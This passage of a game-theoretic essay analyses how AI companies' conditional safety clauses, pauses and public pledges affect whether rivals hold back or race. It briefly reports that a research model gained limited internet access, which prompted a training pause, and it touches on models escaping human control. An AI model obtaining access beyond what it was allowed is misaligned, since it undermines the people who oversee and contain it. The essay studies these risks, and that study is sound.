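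The result gives only limited support to matching clauses. It shows that words can carry information even when every speaker wants the listener to do the same thing, which Aumann's argument seemed to rule out. But "dove" is informative in this model only because some players say "hawk". If every AI company, including those that would be quick to race, says it would hold back if the others did, rivals learn very little from the statement. Anthropic's withdrawal of its older promise in February 2026 may have been more informative than the promise itself, since a company that only wanted to lull its rivals would have kept it.

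Baliga and Sjöström give historical examples of both kinds of dove. Winston Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" to Germany for 1913, apparently in earnest, and the Germans responded as hawks. In 1935 Hitler signed a naval agreement with Britain that he had no intention of keeping.

### The price of breaking a promise

A pledge is costless only if breaking it carries no penalty. Suppose a company that breaks its clause loses customers, staff or the goodwill of regulators. At w = 0.25, it gains 1 by deceiving its rival. If the expected penalty were greater than 1, a company that planned to break its clause would do better not to publish one, so only companies that meant to match would publish clauses. The required penalty is 4w, so it also shrinks as rivals respond faster. But 1 is also a company's entire payoff from a joint race in this game, so the penalty would have to be severe.

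Anthropic's experience suggests the real penalty is smaller. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argued in April 2026 that the company had broken promises that people had relied on, even though it had reserved the right to change them. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and that they gained social acceptance for their work as a result. If so, Anthropic had the motive Aumann describes, because it benefited from being believed whether or not it would keep its word. Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic now offers "no commitments, only statements of intent", and that trust among laboratories would be harder to build. Yet the company listed its shares on the stock market nine months after the change.

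Mowshowitz also gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change in advance instead of quietly breaking the policy later. He said he would be proven wrong if the company paused for a long time and lost something important by doing so.

### What a delay can show that a clause cannot

A company can also try to reassure its rivals with a costly gesture. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, finds that such gestures can work if trustworthy players are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. So the gesture has to be one that a company planning to race would not make.

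Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe a two-round version. A trustworthy player gets 2 if both cooperate, 1 for exploiting the other, 0 if neither cooperates and −1 if the other exploits it. An untrustworthy player gets 1 if both cooperate and 2 for exploiting the other, and its other payoffs are the same. The first round is a trial, with these payoffs multiplied by α. Let t be the chance that the other player is trustworthy.

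An untrustworthy player that cooperates in the trial gives up α, whatever the other does, but can then exploit a trustworthy partner in the second round, which is worth 2t on average. It will therefore not pretend if α is at least 2t. A trustworthy player that cooperates gains α if the other is trustworthy and loses α if not, and can also expect 2t from cooperation in the second round. If t is below one half, it will take the risk as long as α is no more than 2t/(1 − 2t). Between these limits, cooperating in the trial is proof of good intentions. If α is smaller, an untrustworthy player will cooperate too, and if it is larger, even a trustworthy player will not take the risk. If t is one third, α must be between 2/3 and 2. If t is 10 per cent, the range narrows to between 0.20 and 0.25.

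Yoder and Haynes tested this on 321 people, mostly students, who played for money. As α rose from 0.2 to 2, the share of cooperative gestures that came from trustworthy players rose from under 60 per cent to nearly 85 per cent. Cooperation between trustworthy players was most common at middling stakes, as the theory predicts, but it was much rarer than predicted. Costly gestures helped, but they did not make up for low initial trust. When trust started low, 60 to 80 per cent of trustworthy pairs still failed to cooperate in the second round, even at middling stakes.

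Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in training its next model is the clearest recent gesture of this kind by an AI company. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time mainly to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to improve its alignment. No security incident had prompted the delay, and Amodei, the CEO, said Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

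Lifland estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which makes it look like a much smaller sacrifice and therefore a weaker signal. A company determined to win the race might accept a late product if its research continued, and it would want to protect its weights from theft anyway. Amodei also writes that responsible practices attract recruits, and that rivals take an interest in a practice once candidates say it is why they chose Anthropic. This suggests that the payoff from restraint is higher than S = 0 implies, but it also makes restraint less informative, because a company might adopt the practice to help with hiring.

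Even so, the delay gives a rival evidence that Appendix A of Anthropic's policy could not. Anthropic held back for some weeks with no assurance that anyone would join it, soon after its stock market listing, when investors were watching. The delay doesn't show whether Anthropic would hold back for a year, or how it would respond if someone else dropped their safeguards. The 14-day waiting period for new models could provide more evidence over time, because Anthropic would have to hold back again with each one. Lifland expects the waiting period to delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks if Anthropic keeps to it throughout. However, Anthropic calls the waiting period an experiment and can end it.

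In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. Even a company determined to race would want to stop a model it could not contain, so the September pause gives rivals little evidence of whether OpenAI would hold back for the sake of a joint agreement. But it does show them that OpenAI can halt its most important work at short notice and start again, an ability that any promise to pause depends on.

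None of these acts was conditional on what a rival did. They are evidence of how much a company is willing to give up, and in a clause the company states when it would do so. To predict whether a company will match, a rival needs to know both.

### Why companies make their promises in public

Companies that doubted one another's public statements could sign an agreement instead, but American competition law makes this risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and courts ordinarily condemn an agreement between competitors to limit output without asking whether it had a good purpose. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a joint pause could fall under this rule, since competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. A safety justification might not help, because the Supreme Court refused to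 let a society of engineers defend its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition endangered the public.

Felstead sees little legal danger when each company decides for itself to pause, because there is no agreement. The danger grows as the companies add commitments, duties to notify one another, verification and penalties for defection. The features that would keep companies to a pause are also the evidence a plaintiff would use to prove an agreement. If each company instead signed a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement would be easier to defend but still risky. Even a company that expected to win in court might not want to spend years facing claims for triple damages. Felstead thinks a law requiring developers to stop at specified danger thresholds would largely remove the problem, but saw no sign in June that Congress was about to pass one.

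The law therefore pushes companies towards separate public statements, which, on Aumann's argument, rivals should disregard. But the law does not assume that such talk has no effect. Farrell and Rabin point out that antitrust law disapproves of competitors even talking to each other about prices. They think experiments and common sense generally support this disapproval, because talk may help firms collude even when each would have said the same thing while planning to cheat.

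## The case that the clause invites the defection it describes

A matching clause does no harm if rivals ignore it, but critics think they will pay attention, because a company that publishes one has announced when it would lower its safeguards. The company gains nothing by looking less committed than it is, so rivals have reason to believe the announcement even though making it requires no sacrifice. The critics fear that this makes companies less confident that the others will keep their safeguards, and so more likely to lower their own.

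### Judging a rival's safeguards

Williams and colleagues expect companies to misjudge both a rival's model and its safeguards, and either mistake can lead a company to loosen its own safeguards for no good reason.

A company may overrate a rival's model if it relies on press releases and published test results, which can be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different tests. It may also underrate the rival's safeguards. Rivals keep some of them secret, tests of a released model may not show what its developer did before release, and different techniques can give the same protection. Companies do not seem to have rigorous ways of measuring how well even their own safeguards work. Competitive pressure makes these errors more likely, because a company in a hurry has a motive to overrate its own precautions and underrate everyone else's.

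Errors of this kind could start a decline that no company intended. Suppose two companies' safeguards both rate 10 on some scale, each company underrates the other's by one point, and each is willing to lower its own to half a point above its estimate of the other's. The first thinks its rival is at 9 and moves down to 9.5. The rival thinks the first is now at 8.5 and moves down to 9. The first then moves to 8.5, and so on. At every step, each company believes it is obeying a rule like OpenAI's, which requires it to stay more protective than the other developer.

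### When following a rival adds no risk

Even if the company has judged its rival correctly, whether it can follow safely depends on the danger. Suppose the rival's model would already help a terrorist make a biological weapon. Williams and colleagues point out that a second such model adds nothing only if the terrorist knows about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and would gain nothing from using both. They think the last condition is unlikely to hold, because models with different strengths can do more harm together than either could alone. The other two are doubtful because a terrorist may never have heard of the rival's more dangerous model and may already be using the company's better-known one.

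The argument is much weaker for accidents, because the harm grows with the number of people exposed. Williams and colleagues cite bad medical advice, delusions that a chatbot encourages and help with suicide attempts. A company's safeguard still protects its own users after a rival drops the same one. If a company with 300 million users dropped a safeguard because a rival with 100 million had done so, the number of people exposed would rise from 100 million to 400 million.

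The argument that "others are doing it anyway" is weaker still for loss of control. If one badly secured model has a 1 per cent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one of two such models escapes is nearly 2 per cent, and if both escaped, each might make the other harder to contain. Anthropic's Appendix A focuses on models that can automate AI research, and loss of control is among the main dangers of such models. The argument is therefore least convincing in the cases most important to the policy.

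Other industries also compare new risks with existing ones, but they seldom let a company measure itself against a poor performer, as a clause that permits weaker safeguards does. A principle in European transport regulation, for example, requires any new system to be no more dangerous than the state of the art. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator that it could relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

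### Sudden and gradual decline

Even if every company judged all this perfectly, Williams and colleagues think standards could fall in two ways. The first is a sudden drop, because a single careless release could meet the conditions in several companies' clauses at once, and they might all lower their safeguards to avoid a competitive disadvantage. Supporters of matching count on this prospect to deter the careless company. But if deterrence fails, the public faces more risk, since the companies punish the lapse by lowering their own safeguards.

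The other decline is gradual. Suppose six companies each make a change that raises the total risk by 5 per cent, which each can honestly describe as small. Together, the changes raise it by 34 per cent. OpenAI's requirement that an adjustment not "meaningfully" increase the overall risk applies to one adjustment at a time, and no company is responsible for adding them up.

Anthropic's February 2026 policy rewrite set off a long dispute on LessWrong over whether the company had given others permission to do less. Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise the first such policies in 2023 and worked on the revision, thought that promises to pause unilaterally had done little good and that it was better to drop them early. He denied that the companies were in a prisoner's dilemma, because some firms not far behind the leaders would see anyone else's pause as an opportunity. Mowshowitz replied that the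 change would make others less willing to make sacrifices and would embolden those who planned to press on regardless. Another participant feared that if no company had to prove its models safe before release, the industry would come to see that as normal.

If Karnofsky is right about the firms he has in mind, they don't need an excuse to defect. The dispute matters for companies that would keep burdensome safeguards under some pressure but drop them under enough. A clause could affect these companies by making a rival look less committed to its safeguards, by giving them an excuse to drop their own, or by leading them to see safeguards as something they trade with competitors rather than something they owe the public.

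### What the announcement reveals

In the matching game with a response time of 40 per cent of the period (w = 0.4), two matchers get 3 each and two droppers get 1 each. If one company drops while the other matches, the dropper gets 2.6 and the matcher gets 0.6. Joint restraint is an equilibrium and gives each company three times the payoff of joint racing, but matching is worthwhile only if a company sees at least an even chance that its rival will match.

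Suppose a company thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its rival is a matcher and a 40 per cent chance that it is a dropper looking for an opportunity. It also thinks that 40 per cent of matchers would publish a permission to lower, compared with 90 per cent of droppers. Out of 100 possible rivals, 24 matchers and 36 droppers would publish one, so if the rival does, the chance that it is a matcher falls to 24 in 60, or 40 per cent. The expected value of matching then falls from 2.04 to 1.56, while that of dropping falls from 1.96 to 1.64. The company should now drop its safeguards, even though the game's payoffs are the same as before.

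The result depends on these percentages, which are invented. If matchers were as likely as droppers to publish the clause, readers could not use it to tell them apart. That is possible, since a prudent company's lawyers might well insist on an escape route whatever its intentions. The effect would also be harmless if companies responded faster. At w = 0.25, matching is the better choice if there is a one-in-five chance that the other company is a matcher, so it would still be better after a fall from 60 to 40 per cent.

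The effect of a clause also depends on what rivals believed before it was published. In the original prisoner's dilemma, a rival that was sure a company would hold back would get 5 by racing and 3 by restraint, so it would have an incentive to exploit an unconditional pledge. Adding a condition removes that opportunity. But in the first section's stag hunt, an unconditional pledge is the best possible reassurance, because nobody wants to race alone. A rival that was 80 per cent sure of the company's restraint would hold back, but if a newly published condition cut that to 60 per cent, it would race. People who think the race is already a stag hunt therefore have more reason to worry about what a clause reveals than people who think it is a prisoner's dilemma.

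### A ready-made excuse

Suppose that in the original prisoner's dilemma, dropping a safeguard damages a company's reputation enough to lower its payoff by 2.5. Racing alone then yields 2.5 instead of 5, and racing against a racer yields −1.5 instead of 1. Restraint yields more whether the other company holds back (3) or races (0), so neither company races, whatever it believes about the other.

Now suppose that "our rival did it first" is an accepted excuse that cuts the penalty for racing to 0.5 when the rival is also racing. Joint racing then gives each company a payoff of 0.5, which is better than holding back alone. Joint restraint is still an equilibrium, but joint racing is now one too, so the excuse has turned a game in which restraint was always best into a stag hunt. A stag hunt is an improvement on the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of matching start from, but it is worse than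 a game in which reputation was already holding companies back.

Experiments suggest that people look for such excuses. Bicchieri, Dimant and Sonderegger (2019), in *It's Not A Lie If You Believe It*, had people in the United States roll an electronic die online and report the result. Reporting a five paid 25 cents and reporting any other number paid nothing, and the experimenters could not trace the rolls. Before rolling, 252 participants guessed whether most people in an earlier session had lied (most had not), and earned another 25 cents if they were right. Only half of them knew when they guessed that they would soon be rolling for money themselves.

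| | Knew they would roll | Found out later |
|---|---|---|
| Guessed that most people had lied | 62.7% | 38.1% |
| Reported a five | 40.5% | 21.4% |

If everyone had reported honestly, about 17 per cent of the reports would have been fives. People who saw a chance to cheat persuaded themselves that cheating was common, and then cheated more. Those who had formed their opinion before they had a motive to distort it mostly stayed honest.

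Another 256 people guessed whether most participants had approved of lying. Knowing about the roll did not significantly change their guesses, and about 40 per cent of each group reported a five. Bicchieri and colleagues conclude that these people had no need to distort their beliefs, because thinking that others disapproved of lying did not stop them from lying.

A company deciding whether a rival has "comparable safeguards" is in an uncomfortably similar position. It knows what it stands to gain, and the evidence is vague enough to interpret in its own favour. But the participants had only 25 cents at stake and needed an excuse only for themselves, since nobody would ever know what they had done. A company has to persuade its board, its staff and outsiders. Bicchieri and colleagues note that an earlier experiment, by Johannes Abeler and others, also shifted people's beliefs about how common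 lying was but found no effect on how much they lied. They suggest that concern for reputation may have offset the effect in that experiment, and that their own online setting weakened that concern. AI companies act under their own names, so the earlier result may be the better guide.

Courts may not accept the excuse either. Williams and colleagues warn that a company that recognises a danger, guards against it and then relaxes its safeguards because a competitor did will find it hard to argue that the resulting harm was unforeseeable. They draw an analogy with a worker who develops cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure in any two would have been enough. Each mine's operator could argue that the other mines would have caused the illness anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all the operators liable.

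### From obligation to bargain

A company that regards a safeguard as an obligation keeps it without asking what competitors are doing. Once the company treats the safeguard as its side of a bargain, it reconsiders keeping it each time a competitor lapses, and it may want something in return for restoring a safeguard it has dropped.

Many people already treat obligations as conditional, whatever they say about them. In *Do the right thing*, Bicchieri and Xiao (2009) studied dictator games, in which one person divides a sum of money with a partner who has no say. They told some of the deciders what most people in an earlier session had done, some what most had thought right, and some both. Among those who heard only that most people had shared fairly, 52 per cent did the same, against 33 per cent of those who heard only that most had been selfish. When the message was about what most people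 thought right, 48 per cent shared fairly after hearing that it was fair sharing, and 21 per cent after hearing that it was selfishness.

The informative cases are those where the two messages conflicted. When people heard that most others approved of selfishness but had acted fairly, 45 per cent shared fairly, more than twice the figure for those who heard only about the approval. When people heard that others approved of fairness but had acted selfishly, their choices were closer to those of people who had heard only about the selfish acts, although the differences were not statistically significant. Across the experiment, people's expectations about what others would do predicted their own choices, and once Bicchieri and Xiao controlled for these, expectations about what others would approve of did not.

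This weakens the complaint that a clause makes an unconditional obligation conditional, since the obligation probably already depended on other people's conduct. It also suggests that Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry will have little influence if its own conduct falls short of them. Similarly, in a follow-up to the die experiment, Bicchieri and colleagues found that 77 per cent of people who learned that most participants had been honest concluded that most disapproved of lying. Only 48 per cent of those who learned that most disapproved of lying concluded that most had been honest.

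For a bargain over safeguards to work, companies must also match each other's improvements as reliably as they match lapses. Santos-Pinto (2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which lying was contagious but truth-telling was not. Bicchieri, Dimant and colleagues (2022), in *Social proximity and the erosion of norm compliance*, found that people copied their peers' violations but not their compliance, so standards fell quickly. When the peers were socially close, people copied both, and the decline stopped. If companies behaved like the more distant peers, safeguards under a matching clause would weaken after each lapse and not recover after each improvement. The leading AI companies are few and watch one another closely, which may make them more like the socially close peers. But the participants in these experiments were individuals following a crowd, with no strategic reason to reward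 or punish anyone, and none had announced a condition in advance. The experiments show how conditional behaviour can decay, but they do not test whether publishing the condition speeds up the decay.

### Did the clauses spread, and did safeguards weaken?

The dates fit the idea that one company's clause encourages the next. Anthropic widened its provision in October 2024, and the other five companies' versions appeared between February and April 2025.

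Imitation is only one explanation, though. In 2023, METR had already advised companies to write this kind of flexibility into their policies, so that careful developers would not stop while careless ones rushed ahead. Several companies may have drawn on that advice, and they also faced the same competitors. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were publishing their first frameworks, so the comparison with other models did not replace anything stricter. Only OpenAI and Google DeepMind added it to an existing framework that lacked it, and Google DeepMind removed its broadest version seven months later. In their October 2025 count, Williams and colleagues could identify no such provision in seven of the thirteen published frameworks. Publishing one also exposed a company to criticism. Fortune (2025) was reporting criticism of OpenAI's line about rivals by 16 April, the day after the framework's date.

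There is little sign that safeguards weakened in the months that followed. In a late 2025 comparison of company practices, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4.5 under its stricter ASL-3 standard. OpenAI was treating GPT-5 as High capability for biological and chemical risks, with protections that included refusal training, real-time monitoring and action against users' accounts. The Institute could find no public safety framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. OpenAI or Anthropic could have used these companies as an excuse to weaken safeguards, at least if the companies' models were capable enough to count under the clauses, but neither is known to have done so. The clauses may still have slowed improvements, an effect that this kind of comparison could not detect.

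The critics' best evidence is that in 2026 Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, partly because other developers might not pause, which is the reasoning that a clause legitimizes. But Anthropic did this by rewriting its policy, without invoking the permission it already had, and no rival is known to have dropped safeguards because of its example. OpenAI's two training pauses in the following months had other causes, but they are not what one would expect if Anthropic's retreat had freed OpenAI from restraint.

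### Replies to the critics

Defenders of conditional policies can say that the alternative is a secret breach. OpenAI promises to announce any adjustment, which would give rivals, customers and governments a chance to object. Even Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for its openness. This defense is sound but incomplete, because a public adjustment also gives the next company a precedent to cite.

Defenders of the clause can also say that critics compare it with an unconditional pledge that would not have held. If rivals never believed Anthropic's old promise, replacing it cannot have lowered by much their estimate of the chance that Anthropic would hold back. Karnofsky thought the new text about competitors would have only small effects, good or bad, and described it as a signal of intentions that was not meant to solve the coordination problem.

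However, he gives the old promise more credit than this reply does. He believes it led Anthropic to make its models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons than they would otherwise have been, because the work needed many busy teams to cooperate and the policy gave them a common goal. So a pledge can do good for two and a half years before it fails. But he also found that later requirements, which the company could not meet without stopping, perhaps for years, pushed people towards arguing that its models were not dangerous enough to trigger them. A developer is thus tempted to misjudge its own model under an unconditional rule, much as it is tempted to misjudge a rival's under a conditional one.

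OpenAI's conditions address part of the criticism. A company that obeyed them could not be the first to weaken its safeguards, and could not weaken them below those of the rival it was following. That rules out a deliberate race to the bottom among companies with the same clause, but not an accidental one that begins when each underestimates the other's safeguards. The promise to share information would help only if outsiders could use it to compare both companies' safeguards on the same scale. The die experiment suggests also settling the facts before anyone has a stake in them. An outside evaluator could rate every leading company's safeguards on a fixed schedule, and a company that wanted to use its clause would have to rely on the latest rating, made before it had a model waiting for release.

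## What each company must believe about its rivals

A company willing to match its rival's safety measures still has to judge whether the rival would do the same. It could trust a rival that won't or distrust one that would, and how sure it needs to be depends on how bad each mistake would be.

If the company matches and its rival drops, it gets S instead of P until it responds, which costs it w(P − S). If it drops and the rival would have matched, it gets P + w(T − P) when it could have had R, so it loses R − P − w(T − P). The critical belief is the first loss as a share of the two added together:

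q* = w(P − S) / [R − P − w(T − P) + w(P − S)].

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the required probability is w / (2 − 3w). A company must believe there is at least a 20 per cent chance that its rival will match when w is 0.25, 50 per cent when w is 0.4 and 69 per cent when w is 0.45, and it must be certain when w is 0.5.

Joint restraint is therefore an equilibrium up to w = 0.5, but racing is risk-dominant between 0.4 and 0.5. Over a year, those limits correspond to response times of 4.8 and 6 months. Two companies that each took five and a half months to respond would both keep their safeguards if each were sure the other would, but both would drop them if each thought the other had a 50% chance of doing so.

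The payoff for restraint alone, S, does not affect whether joint restraint is an equilibrium, but it strongly affects how confident a company must be that its rivals will also show restraint. If a company fears losing the lead for good and puts S at −4 instead of 0, its critical belief at w = 0.25 rises from 20 to 56 per cent. Anthropic's argument for making its promises conditional was in effect that S is low. If it is, joint restraint can remain an equilibrium under a clause without any company being confident enough to try it.

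### When racing risks a disaster

The same gap appears in the models where a shared disaster deters companies from racing. In the LessWrong essay's simple race to superintelligence, p is the chance of disaster, W is the value of winning, |D| is the size of the disaster, and losing is as bad as winning is good. A company that pauses while its rival builds loses (1 − p)W compared with building too. A company that builds while its rival pauses loses p|D| − (1 − p)W. The two losses add up to p|D|, so

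q* = (1 − p)W / (p|D|).

If the disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a stag hunt when the chance of disaster reaches 10 per cent, but pausing becomes risk-dominant only when that chance passes 2/11, or about 18 per cent. An executive who puts the risk at 12 per cent would pause only if at least 81 per cent sure that the rival would pause too. Amodei and Musk have publicly put the risk at 10 per cent or more, and their estimates could easily fall between the two thresholds.

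The threshold also depends on how bad it is to lose. If losing to a rival were three times as bad as winning is good, pausing would become risk-dominant only above 25 per cent.

In RAND's model, the critical belief is the gain from accelerating alone divided by c, the expected harm from a catastrophe. The normal pace is therefore risk-dominant only if the harm is more than twice the gain.

| Model, with the numbers used so far | Joint restraint is an equilibrium | Restraint is also risk-dominant |
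|---|---|---|
| Matching | w up to 0.5 | w below 0.4 |
| Race to superintelligence, disaster nine times as bad as winning is good | p above 10% | p above 18% |
| RAND, with a gain of 2 from accelerating alone | c above 2 | c above 4 |

### More than one rival

Anthropic's duty to hold applies only if "all competitors" with highly capable models have strong safeguards. Suppose there are five such competitors, and one that races harms a restrained company as much as all five would. The critical belief is then the minimum probability the company must assign to all five showing restraint. If the five decide independently, the company must be 72 per cent sure that each will do so at w = 0.25, since 0.72 to the fifth power is about 0.2. At w = 0.45 it must be 93 per cent sure of each.

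These figures are lower than Anthropic's own standard. If "strong evidence" means 95 per cent confidence in each of five independent rivals, the chance that all five are holding back is 77 per cent, which is enough to justify restraint in either case. If it means 95 per cent confidence in all five together, Anthropic would have to be 99 per cent sure of each. A company that responds within three months could justify holding back on much weaker evidence.

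Assuming that the companies decide independently is probably too pessimistic. They read the same safety research, hire from the same pool and answer to some of the same governments, so whatever persuades one to hold back may persuade the others. If all five were certain to act alike, a 20 per cent chance that they would hold back would be enough at w = 0.25. But the same connections mean that news of one company dropping its safeguards can make the others more likely to drop theirs.

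Policy can also change the number of companies. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, too many firms race, even at an expected loss. Consolidation sometimes improves welfare in that model, and adding a cautious public developer can too.

### Doubts about doubts

A rival decides in the same way, so its choice depends on what it believes about the company. Suppose w is 0.45 and a company has no doubts about its rival's motives. The company should still drop its safeguards if it thinks there is only a 60 per cent chance that the rival is confident enough to hold back. The rival may in turn be worrying about the company's doubts.

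*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows how much damage such doubts can do. Its example can be retold for two AI companies with the first section's payoffs. Usually they are in the prisoner's dilemma. Occasionally a new danger puts them in the stag hunt, where each needs to be two-thirds sure that the other will cooperate before cooperating itself. Only the first company can tell when this happens. Its computer then sends a message to the second company's computer, which automatically confirms receipt. The first computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1 per cent chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does. Each company then sees how many messages its own computer has sent before choosing what to do.

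If the second company has received no message, it concludes that the two companies are almost certainly still in the prisoner's dilemma, and it races. Suppose the first company knows about the danger and has sent one message but has had no reply. Either its message got lost, which had a 1 per cent chance, or the message arrived and the reply got lost, which had a 0.99 per cent chance. It is therefore slightly more likely than not that the second company heard nothing and is racing. The first company needs at least a 67 per cent chance that the second will hold back, but the chance is below 50 per cent, so it races too.

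If the second company has received and confirmed one message but heard nothing more, it faces the same calculation. Its confirmation probably got lost, in which case the first company is in the position just described and is racing. The argument repeats for any number of messages, so both companies still race even when they know about the danger, know that the other knows, and so on through dozens of levels. They will usually have that much knowledge, because their computers will exchange about a hundred messages on average.

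Rubinstein calls the example paradoxical, and real executives don't reason through dozens of levels. The chain also depends on a high critical belief. If the companies respond quickly enough that each will hold back given a 20 per cent chance that its rival will too, the first company holds back after sending a single message, because it puts the chance that the message arrived at 49.7 per cent. Endless doubt about what the other side knows therefore stops the companies from holding back only when racing is risk-dominant, or very nearly so.

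*Faulty Communication* finds that Rubinstein's conclusion still holds when messages are timed more realistically, and when more than two players meet publicly but never all together. Publishing a clause avoids this problem for the wording, since every company can read it and knows that the others can. But the problem can remain for evidence that a company is obeying its clause, because much of that evidence passes privately between the company, its evaluators and perhaps a government.

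### How doubt spreads between companies

In 1993 the economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme found a similar effect without any messages in what they called global games. In these games, each player sees the true payoffs with a small private error, so each has to guess what the other has seen. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) works through their example of two investors, which fits two AI companies just as well.

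Let θ measure how favourable conditions are to restraint. A company that restrains itself instead of racing gains θ if its rival also restrains itself, and θ − 1 if its rival races. Restraint is therefore dominant (the better choice whatever the rival does) if θ is above 1, and racing is dominant if θ is below 0. Between 0 and 1, the companies are in a stag hunt with a critical belief of 1 − θ, meaning that restraint is the better choice for a company if it thinks the probability of its rival's restraint is higher than that.

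Suppose each company has its own estimate of θ, with a typical error of 0.1, and no other information. A company whose estimate is below 0 races. A company whose estimate is just above 0 would hold back if it were sure its rival would too, but it sees nearly a 50 per cent chance that the rival's estimate is below 0 and that the rival is therefore racing. So it races as well, as does any company with an estimate up to about 0.15. A company at 0.16 must then consider that rivals below 0.15 will race, which raises the threshold for holding back to 0.25. Repeating this reasoning raises it to 0.31, then 0.36, but never past 0.5. Similar reasoning applies from 1 downwards. A company just below 1 knows that its rival may well have an estimate above 1 and be sure to hold back, so it holds back too, and this continues down to 0.5.

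The two processes meet at 0.5 because a company whose estimate is exactly at the switching point has no reason to think its rival's estimate is higher or lower than its own. It therefore gives its rival even odds of choosing either action, and risk dominance is tested at the same odds. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare presents Carlsson and van Damme's more general result that in two-player, two-action games, this reasoning selects the risk-dominant equilibrium as long as the estimates contain some error, however small.

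Adding companies makes the test harder to pass. If there are six, each is equally likely to have the estimate least favourable to restraint, so a company at the switching point puts a one-in-six chance on all five rivals having higher estimates than its own. If it needs all five to hold back, the critical belief must be below one sixth, which in the matching game requires w below 0.22. In a one-year period, companies with one rival can still hold back despite this kind of doubt if they respond within 4.8 months, but with five rivals they must respond in less than 2.7 months.

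### Whether restraint is ever dominant

The argument selects a single equilibrium only because each action is dominant for some values of θ, which gives both doubt and reassurance a starting point. Morris and Shin call this assumption "limit dominance". The matching game doesn't satisfy it, because only one of the actions is ever dominant.

Suppose each company sees w imperfectly. If w is above 0.5, a company does better to drop its safeguards whatever its rival does. A company that estimates w at just below 0.5 drops its safeguards too, because its rival may have seen a figure above 0.5. The same reasoning applies to lower and lower estimates until it stops at 0.4. A company that puts w at 0.45 therefore drops its safeguards, even though joint restraint would be an equilibrium if everyone knew the figure. No similar chain of reasoning leads companies to keep their safeguards when w is below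 0.4, because for any w above 0 the best reply to a rival that drops its safeguards is to do the same.

Universal racing is always an equilibrium, because if all the other companies drop their safeguards whatever they see, no company can gain by keeping its own. This holds even at w = 0.05, where a 3 per cent chance that the rival will match would justify matching. When racing is sometimes dominant and restraint never is, small uncertainties can rule out restraint but not racing.

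An AI company would race no matter what its rivals did if, for example, it expected them to take more than half the period to respond, or thought a disaster very unlikely. The firms Karnofsky describes, which would treat anyone else's pause as an opportunity, may already be in that position. It is harder to find situations in which a company would hold back no matter what its rivals did, and the models differ on them.

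In the simple race to superintelligence, no company would hold back while its rival builds unless disaster were certain, because building is otherwise better by (1 − p)W. The leading firm in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* comes closest, since it slows down alone when the hazard is high enough. Fudenberg and Koh show that perpetual racing is then not an equilibrium of any kind. They also find that faster safety research doesn't reliably rule out perpetual racing. If the hazard rises linearly as the frontier moves ahead of the safety threshold, universal racing remains an equilibrium for some levels of danger even when safety advances almost as fast as the companies can.

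Restraint could also be dominant if a second racer made a disaster more likely. In the earlier table, racing by anyone brings an expected loss of 3. If a second racer raised that loss above 4, a company would do better to hold back even against a rival that raced.

What a company must believe about its rivals depends largely on whether the company that takes a risk is the one that suffers from it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people play a race in which an unsafe step moved them forward 1.5 places and a safe one moved them forward 1, but each unsafe choice raised their own risk of a setback. The experimenters expected people to choose safe steps more often when the maximum risk was higher. If a private risk is high enough, it can make safety worthwhile whatever the other player does. A shared risk doesn't give a company that reason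 to be safe once somebody else is racing, because the company then faces the risk whether or not it races too.

Governments could turn some of the shared risk into a private one by fining companies that race. In the original prisoner's dilemma, a fine of more than 2, with no exception for companies whose rivals raced first, would make restraint dominant. In a global game, a fine that applied only in the most dangerous conditions could also encourage restraint outside them. A company just short of those conditions would know that its rival might believe they had been reached and hold back, which could reassure it enough to hold back too. This effect would reach only cases where restraint is risk-dominant, so in the matching game it wouldn't help companies that put w above 0.4. No one has tested whether companies would reason this way about a law.

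### What public news changes

The discussion so far has assumed that each company relies on its own information. But AI companies also read the same evaluations and news reports, and know that their rivals do. Morris and Shin add a public signal to their example and find that it affects behaviour more than its content would justify, because each player also learns something from it about what the others believe.

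For instance, suppose an outside evaluator publishes an estimate of θ, and that this estimate and each company's private one have the same typical error of 0.5. A company then holds back only if its overall estimate, combining both sources, is above 0.75 when the published figure is one third, or above 0.25 when it is two thirds. So after bad public news, a company with an overall estimate of 0.7 will race because it expects the news to have discouraged its rival. Without the news, it would comfortably have held back at that estimate. When the published figure is one half, a small change in it affects the company's choice almost five times as much as it would if the company used the figure only to estimate θ.

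Morris and Shin cite Michael Chwe's research on television advertising as indirect evidence for this. Advertisers paid a premium for the Super Bowl's huge audience when they were selling things that people want more if others have them too, such as a type of computer.

If public information becomes too accurate compared with private information, there is no longer a single equilibrium. In the example, several equilibria can return once both typical errors fall to 0.3. The companies can then coordinate on the published figure, either all holding back or all racing, because each expects the others to do the same. In later slides titled *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, Morris and Shin (2007) acknowledge the criticism that their results depend on the relative accuracy of signals that nobody can identify in real life. This criticism applies especially to AI, where it isn't clear what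 the private errors are or how large they are.

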